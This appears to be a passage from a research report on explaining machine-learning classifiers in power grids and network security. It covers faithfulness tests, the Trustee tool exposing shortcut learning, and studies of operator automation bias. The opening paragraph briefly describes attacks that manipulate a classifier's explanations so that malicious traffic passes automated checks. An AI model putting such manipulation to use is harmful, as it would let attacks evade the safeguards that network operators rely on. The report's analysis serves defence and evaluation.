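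Acting on explanations automatically also gives attackers a new target. Perin and colleagues describe attacks that change an explanation without changing the classifier's output. If the network blocks traffic only when the reasons look strong, an attacker could make them look weak and get traffic through even though the classifier still labels it an attack. Xiao and colleagues warn that even without an attack, a fragile explanation can lead to wrong control decisions without anyone noticing. A company can reduce these risks by letting explanations trigger only cautious actions at first, such as an extra check, and by having engineers regularly read a random sample of the explanations.

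## Whether explanations report what the classifier used

Engineers who read a sample of explanations can reject any that make no sense, but a sensible explanation may still misreport what the classifier used. Checking this requires experiments on the classifier. Researchers remove the inputs that an explanation names and check whether the output changes, compare a surrogate model's outputs with the classifier's, or use cases where they already know the true cause. Any of these tests can mislead when used alone.

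### How to test an explanation

Suppose a traffic classifier gives a connection a score of 0.92 for "attack", and the explanation names five of the classifier's 20 inputs. Replacing those five with neutral values lowers the score to 0.30, while replacing five inputs picked at random lowers it only to 0.85. The named inputs therefore matter more than most. Without the random comparison, the fall to 0.30 would be hard to interpret, because replacing any five inputs can produce a record unlike real traffic, which may itself change the score.

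Removal can also make a correct explanation look wrong. If a burst of failed connections and an unusual port are each enough to raise the alarm, removing only one of them doesn't change the score. An explanation that names only the failed connections would then fail the test, even though they were enough to raise the alarm. A reverse test catches this by starting from a neutral record, adding the failed connections, and checking whether the score rises.

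For a surrogate, the obvious test is how often it gives the same label as the classifier, but rare events distort this number. In the earlier example with 100,000 events, the classifier raised 1,098 alarms. A surrogate that never raised an alarm would agree with it 98.9% of the time and explain none of them. Many researchers therefore use the F1 score, calculated for each class:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

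Here, precision is the share of the surrogate's alarms that the classifier also raised, and recall is the share of the classifier's alarms that the surrogate reproduced. A perfect surrogate scores 1, and one that misses every alarm scores 0.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted simple surrogates to neural networks that predict numbers. Some surrogates matched their network closely but lost its accuracy advantage over simpler models. In several cases they predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. A grid company that bought a neural network for its extra accuracy could therefore get an explanation that closely matches the network's outputs but doesn't account for that accuracy.

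The cleanest test uses a model whose decision rules researchers already know. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) proposes using decision trees to check faithfulness measures. The tree's rules are the true explanation, so a measure that gives them less than a perfect score must be wrong. For a neural network, researchers have no true explanation to compare against. They can generate artificial events and record where they put the cause, but the classifier may have used something other than that cause.

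### The waveform experiment

Chen and colleagues' waveform network shows how much this difference matters, because the simulation gives the exact position of every disturbance. They tested the network on 7,500 waveforms, in five sets of 1,500, covering all 15 types of disturbance, and it labelled about 98% correctly. An occlusion program then slid a 60-reading window, a little less than one cycle, along each 640-reading record and measured how much the probability of the correct label changed at each position.

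To score the result, they compared the highlighted readings with the disturbed ones. Suppose a sag affects 192 readings, or three cycles. The program takes the 192 readings with the highest relevance and calculates

overlap = readings in both sets / readings in at least one set

If 96 of the 192 highlighted readings are among the 192 in the sag, the two sets together contain 192 + 192 − 96 = 288 distinct readings, so the overlap is 96/288, or about 0.33. A perfect match scores 1.

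Eight of the 15 types, including harmonics, scored about 0.997 because the disturbance covers nearly the whole record, so almost any highlighting would match it. The average for all 15 types was 0.65, which mostly reflects these eight. On the other seven types, where the score is informative, the average was 0.26 for a single network and 0.30 when Chen and colleagues averaged the explanations of five networks trained from different random starts. These scores correspond to roughly 41% and 46% of the highlighted readings falling inside the disturbance.

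| Disturbance | One network | Five networks |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillatory transient | 0.654 | 0.601 |
| Swell | 0.618 | 0.773 |
| Sag | 0.291 | 0.364 |
| Interruption | 0.112 | 0.105 |
| Spike | 0.106 | 0.123 |
| Notch | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Impulsive transient | 0.005 | 0.104 |

Chen and colleagues do not report a score for random highlighting. If a disturbance covers a share *d* of the record, picking the same number of readings at random gives an overlap of about *d*/(2 − *d*). That is 0.18 for a sag lasting three cycles out of ten and 0.33 for one lasting five. The score of 0.29 for sags could therefore be better or worse than chance, depending on how long the sags were.

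A low overlap may mean that the explanation is poor. A notch is far narrower than the window of 60 readings, so every window position that covers the notch gets a high score, and the highlighting spreads well beyond it. Chen and colleagues give this reason for the low overlap on notches and impulsive transients.

An explanation that highlights undisturbed readings may also mean that the classifier uses the wrong cues. The network could have learned some quirk of the waveform generator that differs between the classes. It would then label synthetic waveforms very well but fail on real ones, and the explanation would be faithful.

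The network's design could lead to a low score even if the network uses the right evidence. Its last pooling layer keeps only the strongest response of each of 16 filters, and each response depends on 11 neighbouring readings. The label therefore depends on at most 16 short stretches of the waveform, however long the disturbance lasts. In a three-cycle sag, every cycle has a similar dip. If the program blanks out one dip, the others still produce almost the same response, so the probability hardly changes and occlusion assigns that dip little importance.

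A high overlap would not show what the network used either. A program that highlighted the largest departures from a sine wave would score well on most of these disturbances without running the classifier. The experiment measures whether an explanation matches the disturbance, which is useful to an engineer looking for the fault in a record. To learn what the network used, researchers would have to change the highlighted readings and see whether the label changed.

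Real recordings could help rule out quirks of the simulator. Chen and colleagues tested the five networks on two sags measured on the University of Cádiz's power network. The networks labelled both as sags, though in one case they also gave some probability to an oscillatory transient. Two recordings chosen by hand are too few to show whether the networks work on real signals.

### A perfect score for SHAP

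Nanduri and colleagues report a much better result for their fault-detection network, a fidelity of 1.00 for its SHAP explanations. Nanduri and colleagues conclude from this score that the explanations are faithful, and recommend their framework for safety-critical monitoring of power systems. They calculated the score as

fidelity = 1 − [mean squared difference between f(x) and φ₀ + Σφᵢ] / [variance of f(x)]

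where *f*(*x*) is the network's output, φ₀ is the baseline score and the φᵢ are the attributions. The score is 1 when the baseline and the attributions add up to the output in every case. But SHAP attributions add up by design, as Nanduri and colleagues themselves note, so the score mainly checks that the software did its sums correctly.

They argue that the score is still informative because KernelSHAP only approximates the attributions. However, the approximation normally affects how KernelSHAP divides the total among the inputs and leaves the total correct. The weighting formula given earlier has a zero in the denominator when none or all of the inputs are present. These two combinations therefore have infinite weight, which forces KernelSHAP to match the baseline and the actual output exactly. With six inputs, there are only 62 other combinations, so a program can try them all.

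The fidelity score does not test whether each attribution is assigned to the right sensor. For the missed fault, the six attributions were −0.21, +0.11, −0.11, −0.10, −0.07 and −0.07, which add up to −0.45. Reassigning them among the six sensors, so that a current gets the attribution that belongs to a voltage, would make the explanation wrong but leave the total at −0.45 and fidelity at 1.00.

Nanduri and colleagues also compared the network with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The forest scored 0.985, which they took to mean that it was harder to approximate. For any model, correct SHAP values plus the baseline add up to the model's output, so the gap more likely comes from how the values were calculated than from less faithful explanations.

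Their stability score is more useful because a high score isn't guaranteed. It was 0.998 for fault detection but only 0.719 for a network that predicts the energy use of buildings, which means that small changes to the inputs shifted that network's attributions by about 28% of their average size. The fidelity score for the same network was 0.998, so it did not reveal this instability.

A removal test would have been easy to add. An engineer could set the phase C voltage in the missed fault to a typical value, rerun the network and check whether it then detected the fault. A company that sees a fidelity score in a supplier's brochure should ask for the score's formula and a similar removal test.

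### What Trustee found in published traffic classifiers

The strongest evidence that explanations can expose a bad model comes from network security. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, built a tool called Trustee, which extracts a decision tree from any classifier it can query. Unlike the Metis trees described earlier, which replace a neural network, a Trustee tree is a surrogate for engineers to read. The tool works in five steps:

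1. **Train a tree.** Trustee takes a random sample of the data, typically 30%, and trains a tree to predict the classifier's labels.
2. **Correct it.** Trustee finds cases where the tree and the classifier disagree, adds them to the data with the classifier's labels, and trains another tree. It repeats this about 50 times.
3. **Keep the most faithful tree.** This is the one that agrees best with the classifier.
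4. **Prune it.** Trustee keeps only the few branches that cover the most cases, so that a person can read them.
5. **Repeat and choose.** Trustee runs the whole process about ten times and returns the tree that agrees best with the others.

One of the published classifiers was a neural network that separated traffic sent through a virtual private network (VPN) from other traffic. Its developers had reported precision and recall of 99.9% or more. The network read the first 784 bytes of each session, but Trustee's tree reproduced all of the network's labels from only three of those bytes, an F1 score of 1.00.

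The network had learned differences in how the data was recorded, and none of the three bytes had anything to do with VPNs. In the public dataset, all the ordinary traffic had an Ethernet header, a block of addressing data at the start of each packet, but about 90% of the VPN traffic did not. The header shifted the position of everything after it, so byte 49 was the protocol number in most VPN records but part of a computer's hardware address in the others.

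Jacobs and colleagues then tested whether the network relied on the three bytes by changing them in the VPN records to look like ordinary traffic. The tree would get every changed record wrong, but the network's F1 score stayed at 0.955. The tree therefore didn't show what the network relied on, even though its predictions had agreed perfectly with the network's.

Further changes showed that the network had many similar shortcuts to choose from:

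| Bytes changed | Network's F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

The network did no better than chance when 128 of the 784 bytes were changed. The tree showed the right kind of flaw but not its extent. Removing a few bytes made no difference because the bytes carry overlapping information, as with the failed connections and the unusual port.

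Another classifier, a random forest, detected Heartbleed attacks without error on the test data. In these attacks, an attacker tricks a server into sending back part of its memory. Trustee's tree identified the attacks by the size of the server's largest reply. Further inspection showed that they could also be identified by the connection, which the attacker in the dataset never closed between messages. Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 new attacks with the same tool but closed the connection after each leak, and the forest detected none of them. The replies were as large as before, so the tree's rule should still have flagged them, which again suggests that the tree and the classifier relied on different things.

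A third model recognised several kinds of attack from 4,480 individual bits of packet headers with an F1 score of 0.999. Its tree relied on a packet's "time to live", a counter that starts at 64 or 128 depending on the sender's operating system and falls by one at each router. In the dataset, the attacks came from outside the network and the harmless traffic from inside, so the counter differed between them. On traffic that Jacobs and colleagues recorded at the University of California, Santa Barbara, the model's F1 score fell to 0.282, and it missed all 1,344 denial-of-service flows.

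The researchers used the trees to find where these flaws might be, then proved them with altered records and new traffic. An engineer also had to know what byte 49 meant, because Trustee does not interpret its trees. Jacobs and colleagues say their cases were not representative, because they could examine only models whose code and data were public. They also warn that finding no flaw in a tree does not make a classifier trustworthy.

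### What has followed

Later work used Trustee to repair the training data. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) describes a platform for collecting network traffic. One test of the platform trained four different models on the same data. The top parts of the models' Trustee trees were identical and used the time-to-live counter. Almost all the computers that generated harmless traffic had the same value because of the campus network's layout. After the researchers changed how they collected the data, the trees revealed another shortcut, based on how much data a computer reported it could receive. The researchers then collected more varied harmless traffic, and the next trees showed no obvious shortcut.

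*When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, a January 2025 editorial by Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues, reported on nine models from eight published papers, including those in the original study. They judged none of the models credible and traced every problem to how the training data had been collected, generated, represented or used. One of the papers had more than 4,000 citations.

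Most of the team behind the editorial had also built Trustee, so confirmation from other groups is stronger evidence. In *SoK*, Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025) ran 348 occlusion experiments on leading classifiers of encrypted traffic and found that design mistakes led the classifiers to overfit, or learn details peculiar to the training data. Most of the classifiers they reviewed had used some unencrypted traffic, because the standard datasets were old. In *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025) found that models pre-trained on large amounts of traffic performed poorly without the shortcuts, which would be absent in real use.

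According to *ProtoTab* (2026), the accuracy of representative models fell by more than 20 percentage points when recent reassessments removed fields that identify the sender or session and stopped packets from the same session appearing in both training and test data. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026) likewise attributes much of the performance it measured to shortcuts. *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic* (2026) reports that the advantage of elaborate pre-trained models over simple classifiers becomes much less evident once researchers control for shortcuts, which also bears on Rudin's claim about accuracy.

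Some researchers now look for shortcuts without explaining a model. Wang and colleagues object that tools like Trustee depend on the particular classifier and explanation method. They instead measure how strongly each packet field is associated with the labels in a dataset, correcting for chance association. An expert then checks the highest-scoring fields for any with no sensible connection to the label, such as a checksum. Wang and colleagues applied this method to 19 public datasets.

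A search of the data can find a shortcut before anyone trains a model, which takes less work than finding it afterwards. But the search can't show whether a given classifier uses the shortcut, and it needs the training data, which a supplier may keep secret. A buyer could still run Trustee on its own traffic, because the tool only has to query the model. Attackers can also learn from a decision tree that shows engineers which cues a classifier relies on.

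### When methods disagree

Chen and colleagues also compared the explanation methods occlusion, LIME and Grad-CAM on the same group of five networks. Grad-CAM uses a neural network's internal values to find the parts of the record that most affect its score. For swells, the overlap with the real disturbance was 0.773 with occlusion, 0.486 with LIME and 0.308 with Grad-CAM. For interruptions, the overlap was highest with Grad-CAM, at 0.246, and lowest with occlusion, at 0.105. Since the networks and the waveforms were the same, the methods must often have highlighted different readings.

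Chen and colleagues also calculated how much of the total relevance fell inside the disturbance. On the seven informative types, LIME placed 41% of it there and occlusion only 15%, although occlusion had the better overlap. A supplier could therefore honestly describe either method as more accurate. Averaging five networks made the occlusion explanations slightly worse by the relevance measure, lowering the share from 17% to 15%.

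LIME and SHAP can legitimately disagree about the same alarm because they answer different questions about it. But an engineer can't assume that this is why they disagree, and their agreement is only weak evidence that they report what the classifier used. The netUnicorn paper found that LIME and SHAP supported the suspicion about the time-to-live counter, but it called this evidence necessary and not sufficient. Collecting different data was a better way to settle the question.

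### What attributions and surrogates cannot show

The attributions in the earlier SHAP example did not show how two inputs interacted. Attributions can mislead even when a classifier has a single input, such as the loading of a line. Suppose the classifier's score is 0.10 at a baseline loading of 60% and 0.90 at the current loading of 100%. Any method whose attributions add up to the change in score must give loading 0.80, because it is the only input. Loading gets the same 0.80 whether the score rises steadily between the two points or peaks at 0.95 when loading is 90% and then falls to 0.90.

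If an operator cuts the loading from 100% to 90%, the score that rises steadily with loading falls to 0.70, but the other rises to 0.95. The attribution is 0.80 in both cases, so it can't show whether the score will fall or rise. SHAP and integrated gradients both add up in this way, and more computing power would not help, because the attribution doesn't contain the missing information. Rerunning the classifier at 90%, as a counterfactual search does, would show the effect directly.

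The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites a proof that engineers can convert any random forest into a surrogate, a single decision tree that always gives the same answer. But even the smallest such tree may be too large to read. Before pruning, Trustee's tree for the Heartbleed forest had 899 nodes. Deciding whether a given tree always matches a given forest is also NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. For large models, engineers usually have to settle for agreement on a sample, which can mislead, as the VPN tree showed.

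Local surrogates also fit less well as models get more complex. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) tested LIME on five datasets with neural networks of increasing complexity. The fit of its usual surrogates, linear formulas and ordinary decision trees, fell drastically or collapsed. A surrogate that splits cases gradually, instead of at sharp thresholds, fit much better, but it is harder to read because it takes on some of the black box's complexity.

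### Reporting the spread

One reply to these problems is to show how uncertain an explanation is. Chen and colleagues propose training several networks, explaining each one, and reporting the average together with the spread. For each reading in a waveform,

total variance = variance between networks + average variance from the explanation method's random draws

Occlusion has no random draws, so all the spread in its explanations comes from differences between the networks. LIME samples at random, so engineers would have to repeat the explanation several times for each network to separate the spread due to sampling from the spread due to the networks. The screen could then highlight only the readings that the explanations mark as important for, say, four networks out of five.

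Engineers could wrongly assume that the range of relevance across a few networks will almost certainly contain another network's value. Chen and colleagues took the lowest and highest relevance from four networks and found that the fifth fell between them 60.1% of the time. The expected rate is 60%, because each of the five networks is equally likely to have the lowest or the highest value, so the fifth has a two-in-five chance of falling outside the range.

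Small changes to the input can also alter the explanation. On the seven informative types, noise with a thousandth of the signal's power cut the overlap between the old and new highlighted readings to 0.27. Shifting the waveform by four readings and then realigning the explanations left an overlap of at least 0.70. Real meters constantly produce noise, so an explanation that looks precise on a clean record may be much less precise in service. A supplier could measure this effect by adding typical meter noise to recorded events and explaining them again.

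Spread shows whether an explanation is stable, but it does not reveal mistakes that all the networks share. Networks trained on the same data tend to share mistakes, as the identical trees in the netUnicorn study suggest. Five networks trained on the VPN dataset might well agree that the header bytes matter, producing a narrow spread, and still all fail on traffic that someone else recorded.

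## Whether explanations improve operators' decisions

Even a faithful and stable explanation is worth showing to operators only if it helps them accept right outputs and reject wrong ones more often than they would without it. Researchers have rarely tested this with grid or network operators, and there appears to be no published result from a grid control room.

### Why trust and accuracy are poor measures

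Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, define appropriate reliance as using automation when it is right and avoiding it when it is wrong. A company has to measure these two rates separately, because overall accuracy can hide a change for the worse. Suppose a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 grid states, and explanations make operators more willing to accept its labels:

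| Operators' response | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a right label | 810 | 882 |
| Reject a right label | 90 | 18 |
| Reject a wrong label | 50 | 30 |
| Accept a wrong label | 50 | 70 |
| **Correct decisions** | **860** | **912** |

With explanations, operators' accuracy rises from 86.0% to 91.2%, but they catch only 30% of the wrong labels, down from 50%. If accepting a wrong label does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the explanations make the grid less safe, because total harm rises from 590 units to 718.

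Trust is an even less direct measure of decision quality. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, a review of 229 papers, notes that researchers often measure reliance from behaviour but usually measure trust by asking people. Someone who reports more trust in a tool may be accepting more of its mistakes. In *Survey Perspective* (2025), based on a survey of 248 people and 24 interviews about security operations, staff were willing to accept explained outputs even when the model was less accurate. This finding is useful for product design, but it also raises the concern that explanations that look good could lead staff to accept wrong outputs.

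### ACAT in a simulated control room

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, has tested a neural network called the AI-Based Contingency Action Tool (ACAT). When a simulation shows that losing one piece of equipment would push the grid beyond its limits, ACAT recommends a sequence of actions to prevent this. It is not a classifier, but operators still have to decide whether to accept its output.

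Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance*, tested ACAT with one participant, a power systems research engineer who had worked for several utilities. The engineer worked on each simulated problem both with and without ACAT, on different days, in trials of about ten minutes. Without ACAT, the engineer was slightly faster and took slightly fewer actions, but neither difference was statistically significant.

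The engineer often ignored ACAT's recommendations, which partly explains why ACAT made so little difference. ACAT identified equipment by bus number, while operators know substations by name, and its advice often departed from normal procedures. Average ratings for different aspects of trust were between 1.7 and 2.3 out of 5. Heart-rate measurements suggested slightly more mental effort early in the trials with ACAT, possibly because the engineer was scrutinising advice that seemed doubtful.

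Ignoring a tool is a mistake only if its advice is sound. Wenskovitch and colleagues found serious limitations in ACAT, so the engineer may have been right to ignore it. They concluded that more transparency alone may not build trust in such a tool, and that developers should also consider improving its performance.

Actions are also harder to score than labels, because a grid problem can have several good solutions. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022) therefore proposes two penalties, one for how far the grid remains outside its limits and one for how much the operator had to change, for example by raising or lowering generator output.

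*Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust* (Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues, 2023) used penalties of this kind in experiments with operations engineering staff on a 118-bus model grid. The staff reduced the total system penalty in 85% of scenarios. On the penalty for continuous actions, such as changes in generation, a person using the recommender did as well as or better than a person working alone in 57% of scenarios, and better than the recommender alone in 83%.

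The 57% includes ties, so the person with the tool incurred a higher penalty in the other 43% of scenarios. People improved on the tool's plans much more reliably than the tool did on theirs. The penalty also measures how much people changed, not whether they spotted bad advice. Neither experiment compared recommendations with and without reasons, so the ACAT results concern AI assistance in general more than explanation.

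### GridOptions and the time available

TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid and much of Germany's, uses the GridOptions tool described earlier to plan up to 24 hours ahead. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, the tool's lists of advantages and disadvantages reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance on AI.

In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) observed all eight senior operators who use GridOptions as they worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Four operators finished without help, two asked a question about the substation drawings at the end, and two needed help more often. The average success score was 90 out of 100, while the trust score was a moderate 69.2. The study did not test whether explanations improve operators' decisions.

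A high success score means that the operators could find their way around the tool. The study did not compare the tool with their previous method, so it does not show whether they chose better plans. Viebahn and colleagues point out that the AI never proposed a less suitable solution during the tests, so the operators never had to catch bad advice. Only three operators rated the workload, all at zero, and two of them had been chosen for their excellent results in the first round.

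In the recordings, operators normally compared the plans, opened a table of loads on individual lines, and then opened a drawing of the substation to see the exact switching actions. Some skipped the drawing because they already knew which actions the plan required. This is reasonable for an expert, but an operator who habitually skips the drawing could miss an unexpected switching action in a plan that looks familiar.

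Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, studied how needs change with the time available. In two sessions in TenneT's control room, operators described their reasoning aloud as they worked. Forecasts become more certain as the moment for action approaches, but there is less time to use them. Koster and colleagues designed a different way of working for each stage:

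- **Real time.** After an unplanned outage, the operator limits the calculation to one region and to less than five minutes. The AI returns options with their trade-offs, and the operator chooses one.
- **Later the same day.** The operator and the AI refine a set of plans over several rounds, so that the operator can adopt further measures if the overload gets worse.
- **The day before.** Weather forecasts still disagree. The operator asks the AI to test a plan made for one forecast against another, and may decide to wait.

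An explanation of why a plan works under one forecast and fails under another could be useful the day before but far too long to read after an outage. A single explanation screen would probably suit only one of the three stages. These are design proposals, and Koster and colleagues did not measure whether they lead to better decisions.

### Explained alarms at a power plant

Power-plant operators have evaluated explanations of a tool similar to a classifier. In *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, Dix, Koltermann and colleagues built a dashboard for the coal-fired plant at Boxberg in Germany. As in the XAInomaly system for phone connections, a neural network flags sensor readings that it reconstructs badly. The dashboard shows which sensors contributed most to the reconstruction error and how each reading differed from its expected course. It also shows similar past events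 and related alarms.

In September 2023, Dix and colleagues interviewed five operators, with between a few months and 40 years of experience, for about 15 minutes each. The operators rated each part of the dashboard from 0 ("not helpful at all") to 4 ("absolutely helpful"). All five gave their highest rating to the chart of contributing sensors, because it would help them decide where to send a colleague. They also liked the comparison of actual and expected readings, which otherwise takes many manual steps.

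The operators also objected that less experienced staff could not be expected to recognise the coded sensor names at a glance, so the developers added a translation. Operators could click "object" to mark an alarm as false and help retrain the model, but they worried that a colleague who did this habitually could train the model to stop flagging real problems.

Dix and colleagues intended the explanations to help operators tell true alarms from false ones, but they did not test this. A test would have mixed true and false alarms, shown explanations for only half of them, and counted the operators' mistakes in each half. The high ratings are good evidence that the information is relevant to the job but weak evidence that it improves decisions, especially as the operators had only just seen the dashboard and it was running on old data.

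None of these grid and power-plant studies measured whether explanations help operators accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones, so the main question remains open for control-room staff.

### Controlled studies with security analysts

The evidence is better in security operations centres, where analysts sort large numbers of alerts. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) tested a Microsoft AI agent that judges whether reported emails are malicious. Each of 167 security analysts classified 25 emails under time pressure. A control group of 52 saw the emails in random order, and 59 saw them in the agent's order of priority but without its verdicts. The other 56 saw the agent's order, verdicts and reasons.

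In the trial, analysts who had the agent's help reportedly showed a 77% improvement in verdict accuracy over the control group. They spent more time on malicious emails and did not simply approve the agent's "malicious" verdicts. This is encouraging because the agent was imperfect. It found 80% of the malicious emails, and 80% of the emails it called malicious were malicious.

The trial cannot show how much the reasons contributed, because no group saw the verdicts without them. It also let analysts review emails that the product considered harmless. In normal use the product closes those emails itself, so with the same error rate, one malicious email in five would never reach an analyst, and explanations could not help correct those errors.

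A smaller experiment, described in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), compared four styles of explanation. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style. Two senior analysts had established the correct answers beforehand. *Human-Centered Explainability Is the Next Frontier of AI Security Interfaces*, a blog post that appears to describe this experiment, reports that accuracy was highest with layered explanations, which start with a confidence signal and let the analyst open further detail.

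That result needs confirmation. Participants made 96 judgements with each style, and only 48 of those came from working analysts. If the analysts were right about 80% of the time, chance could easily produce a difference of 16 percentage points between two styles. Participants always saw some form of explanation, so the experiment did not test whether an explanation is better than none.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) is a field study of an AI companion in a working security operations centre. The companion gathers evidence from several systems and drafts a report, and the analyst makes the final decision. Experienced analysts used it during the last four months of the study, after a briefing on its limits. Each analyst chose whether to use it, so a comparison of users with non-users would partly reflect differences between the analysts and which alerts they found difficult. The design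 is still promising because analysts can check the collected evidence directly, whereas feature attributions describe only the model.

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) confirms that there is little evidence on whether explanations improve operators' decisions, particularly when one kind of mistake is much more serious than another. There is even less evidence for operators who monitor telecommunications networks for faults. They receive a similar volume of alerts to security analysts, but equipment faults, unlike many attacks, are not deliberately hidden, so findings from security may not apply to network monitoring.

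### Evidence from other fields

Researchers have run many more experiments with doctors, students and members of the public. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined studies of classification tasks from 27 articles. Haag expressed each result as

effect = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy without) / standard deviation

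Across comparisons involving 7,706 participants, adding explanations to an AI's outputs improved people's scores by an average of 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If the standard deviation were 10 percentage points, this would be an improvement of 0.9 percentage points. AI support with explanations improved scores by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no AI support, so most of the benefit seems to come from the AI's answer.

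The small benefit of explanations is even smaller in studies with a low risk of bias. Haag found an effect of 0.05 in these studies, which was not statistically significant, compared with 0.28 in studies with a high risk. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11 and counterfactuals −0.02, but the differences between types of explanation could be due to chance.

Haag's results concern accuracy, so they cannot rule out the pattern in the table above, where accuracy rises and operators catch fewer mistakes. Bansal, Wu and colleagues found signs of that pattern in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). They noted that explanations had improved results in earlier experiments only when the AI alone was better than both the person and the team, so a participant could score well by always agreeing with the AI. Their own experiment used an AI about as accurate as the participants. Adding explanations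 to the AI's answers did not improve the team's accuracy, but it made people more likely to accept those answers whether they were right or wrong.

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants and concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. Very technical or very simple explanations can reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced staff who know little about AI.

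Keeping a person involved does not guarantee a better result either. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. According to MIT Sloan, where two of them work, combinations were more likely to succeed when people alone outperformed the AI alone.

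A control-room operator may well have information the classifier lacks, such as where crews are working. Most participants in these experiments had no such information, so the average results could underestimate what operators can add. Operators also work under more pressure than most volunteers, which could make them worse at checking the classifier's output. The general evidence is therefore a good reason to doubt that explanations help by default, but it can't establish what would happen in a particular control room.

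### How checking turns into habit

An operator may check a new tool carefully at first and gradually stop. Suppose a classifier gives 20 labels per shift, 99% of them right, and checking one label in a simulator takes three minutes. Checking them all takes an hour per shift. The classifier makes about one mistake every five shifts, so the operator spends about five hours on checks for each mistake found. An operator who keeps approving labels but stops checking them will usually notice no difference for days.

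A more accurate classifier makes the problem worse. At 99.9% accuracy, the operator would spend 50 hours on checks for each mistake. Romeo and Conti cite an earlier review that found the same effect: higher accuracy increased trust and therefore automation bias. In that review, mental overload was the main thing that stopped people from checking, and people were more likely to trust a tool too much when its outputs were hard to verify.

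Automation bias can cause two kinds of error. An operator may act on a false "insecure" label and disconnect a wind farm unnecessarily, or may fail to act on a real overload because the classifier raised no alarm. An explanation attached to an alarm can help only with the first kind of error.

Explanations could slow the decay if they made checking faster. In the example, an explanation that pointed to the one line worth simulating might cut each check from three minutes to 30 seconds, or ten minutes per shift. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) cites Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found in maze experiments that explanations could reduce overreliance when they made the AI's answer easier to verify. An explanation that merely sounds plausible increases overreliance if people read it instead of checking the answer.

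Alarm floods remove even this benefit. If 40 alarms arrive in ten minutes, the operator has 15 seconds for each. Reading a 60-word explanation at 240 words a minute takes that long, which leaves no time to decide. Work at the Boxberg plant is quiet for long periods and gets much busier when something goes wrong, so operators have the most time to read during quiet periods, when there is little to explain.

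Short experiments can easily miss these changes. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to measure effects over repeated use. People might also improve with practice. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that many experiments give participants little opportunity to learn when to rely on the AI, and calls for studies that test learning directly. A grid company could look for either change by comparing operators' decisions in their first and sixth months with a tool.

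### Designs meant to keep people checking

**Showing explanations selectively.** If the software explained only the least certain 5% of outputs, an operator facing 40 alarms would have two explanations to read. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* describes a related grid agent, developed by Marot and colleagues, that alerts operators in advance when it has low confidence in its actions. Explaining only uncertain outputs would leave the operator without an explanation when the classifier is confidently wrong.

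The software could instead respond to the user's trust in the AI. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested this with members of the public answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. When a user's trust was low, the software gave reasons supporting the AI's answer, and when trust was high, it gave reasons against. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. The study is some of the best evidence that the timing of explanations matters, but a control room would need a way to estimate an operator's trust without asking an extra question at every alarm.

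Contrastive explanations give the operator an alternative to weigh, but direct evidence that they help is weak. Haag's average effect for counterfactuals, one form of contrast, has a confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.21, so they could be moderately helpful or harmful. The *Adjust for Trust* results suggest that arguments against the AI's answer can help people who trust it too much. GridOptions applies a similar idea by showing the disadvantages of every plan. A study that included some bad plans could test whether operators reject them.

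The screen could hide the classifier's label until the operator has entered their own judgement. Researchers call designs that make people think before accepting an answer "cognitive forcing". Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in 2021 that several such designs reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. A company that chose its interface by user ratings alone could therefore reject the most effective one.

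*Engaging with AI* (2025) tested six kinds of support with 108 participants making decisions about diabetes. Questions from the AI encouraged reflection but often lowered performance by demanding more mental effort. Asking operators to make a judgement before seeing the classifier's output also takes extra effort, so it suits day-ahead planning better than an outage with five minutes to respond. In a busy operations centre, the software could ask for a first judgement on a random one in 20 alarms, which would also let the company continuously measure how well its staff perform without the classifier.

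**Training in a simulator.** Operators could practise with a classifier set up to make mistakes, and learn afterwards which ones they missed. This option has the least evidence of the four. The engineer in the first ACAT trials became faster with practice, but attributed this to knowing the simulated grid better, not to ACAT. None of the grid or power-plant studies tested whether training helps operators catch an AI's mistakes.

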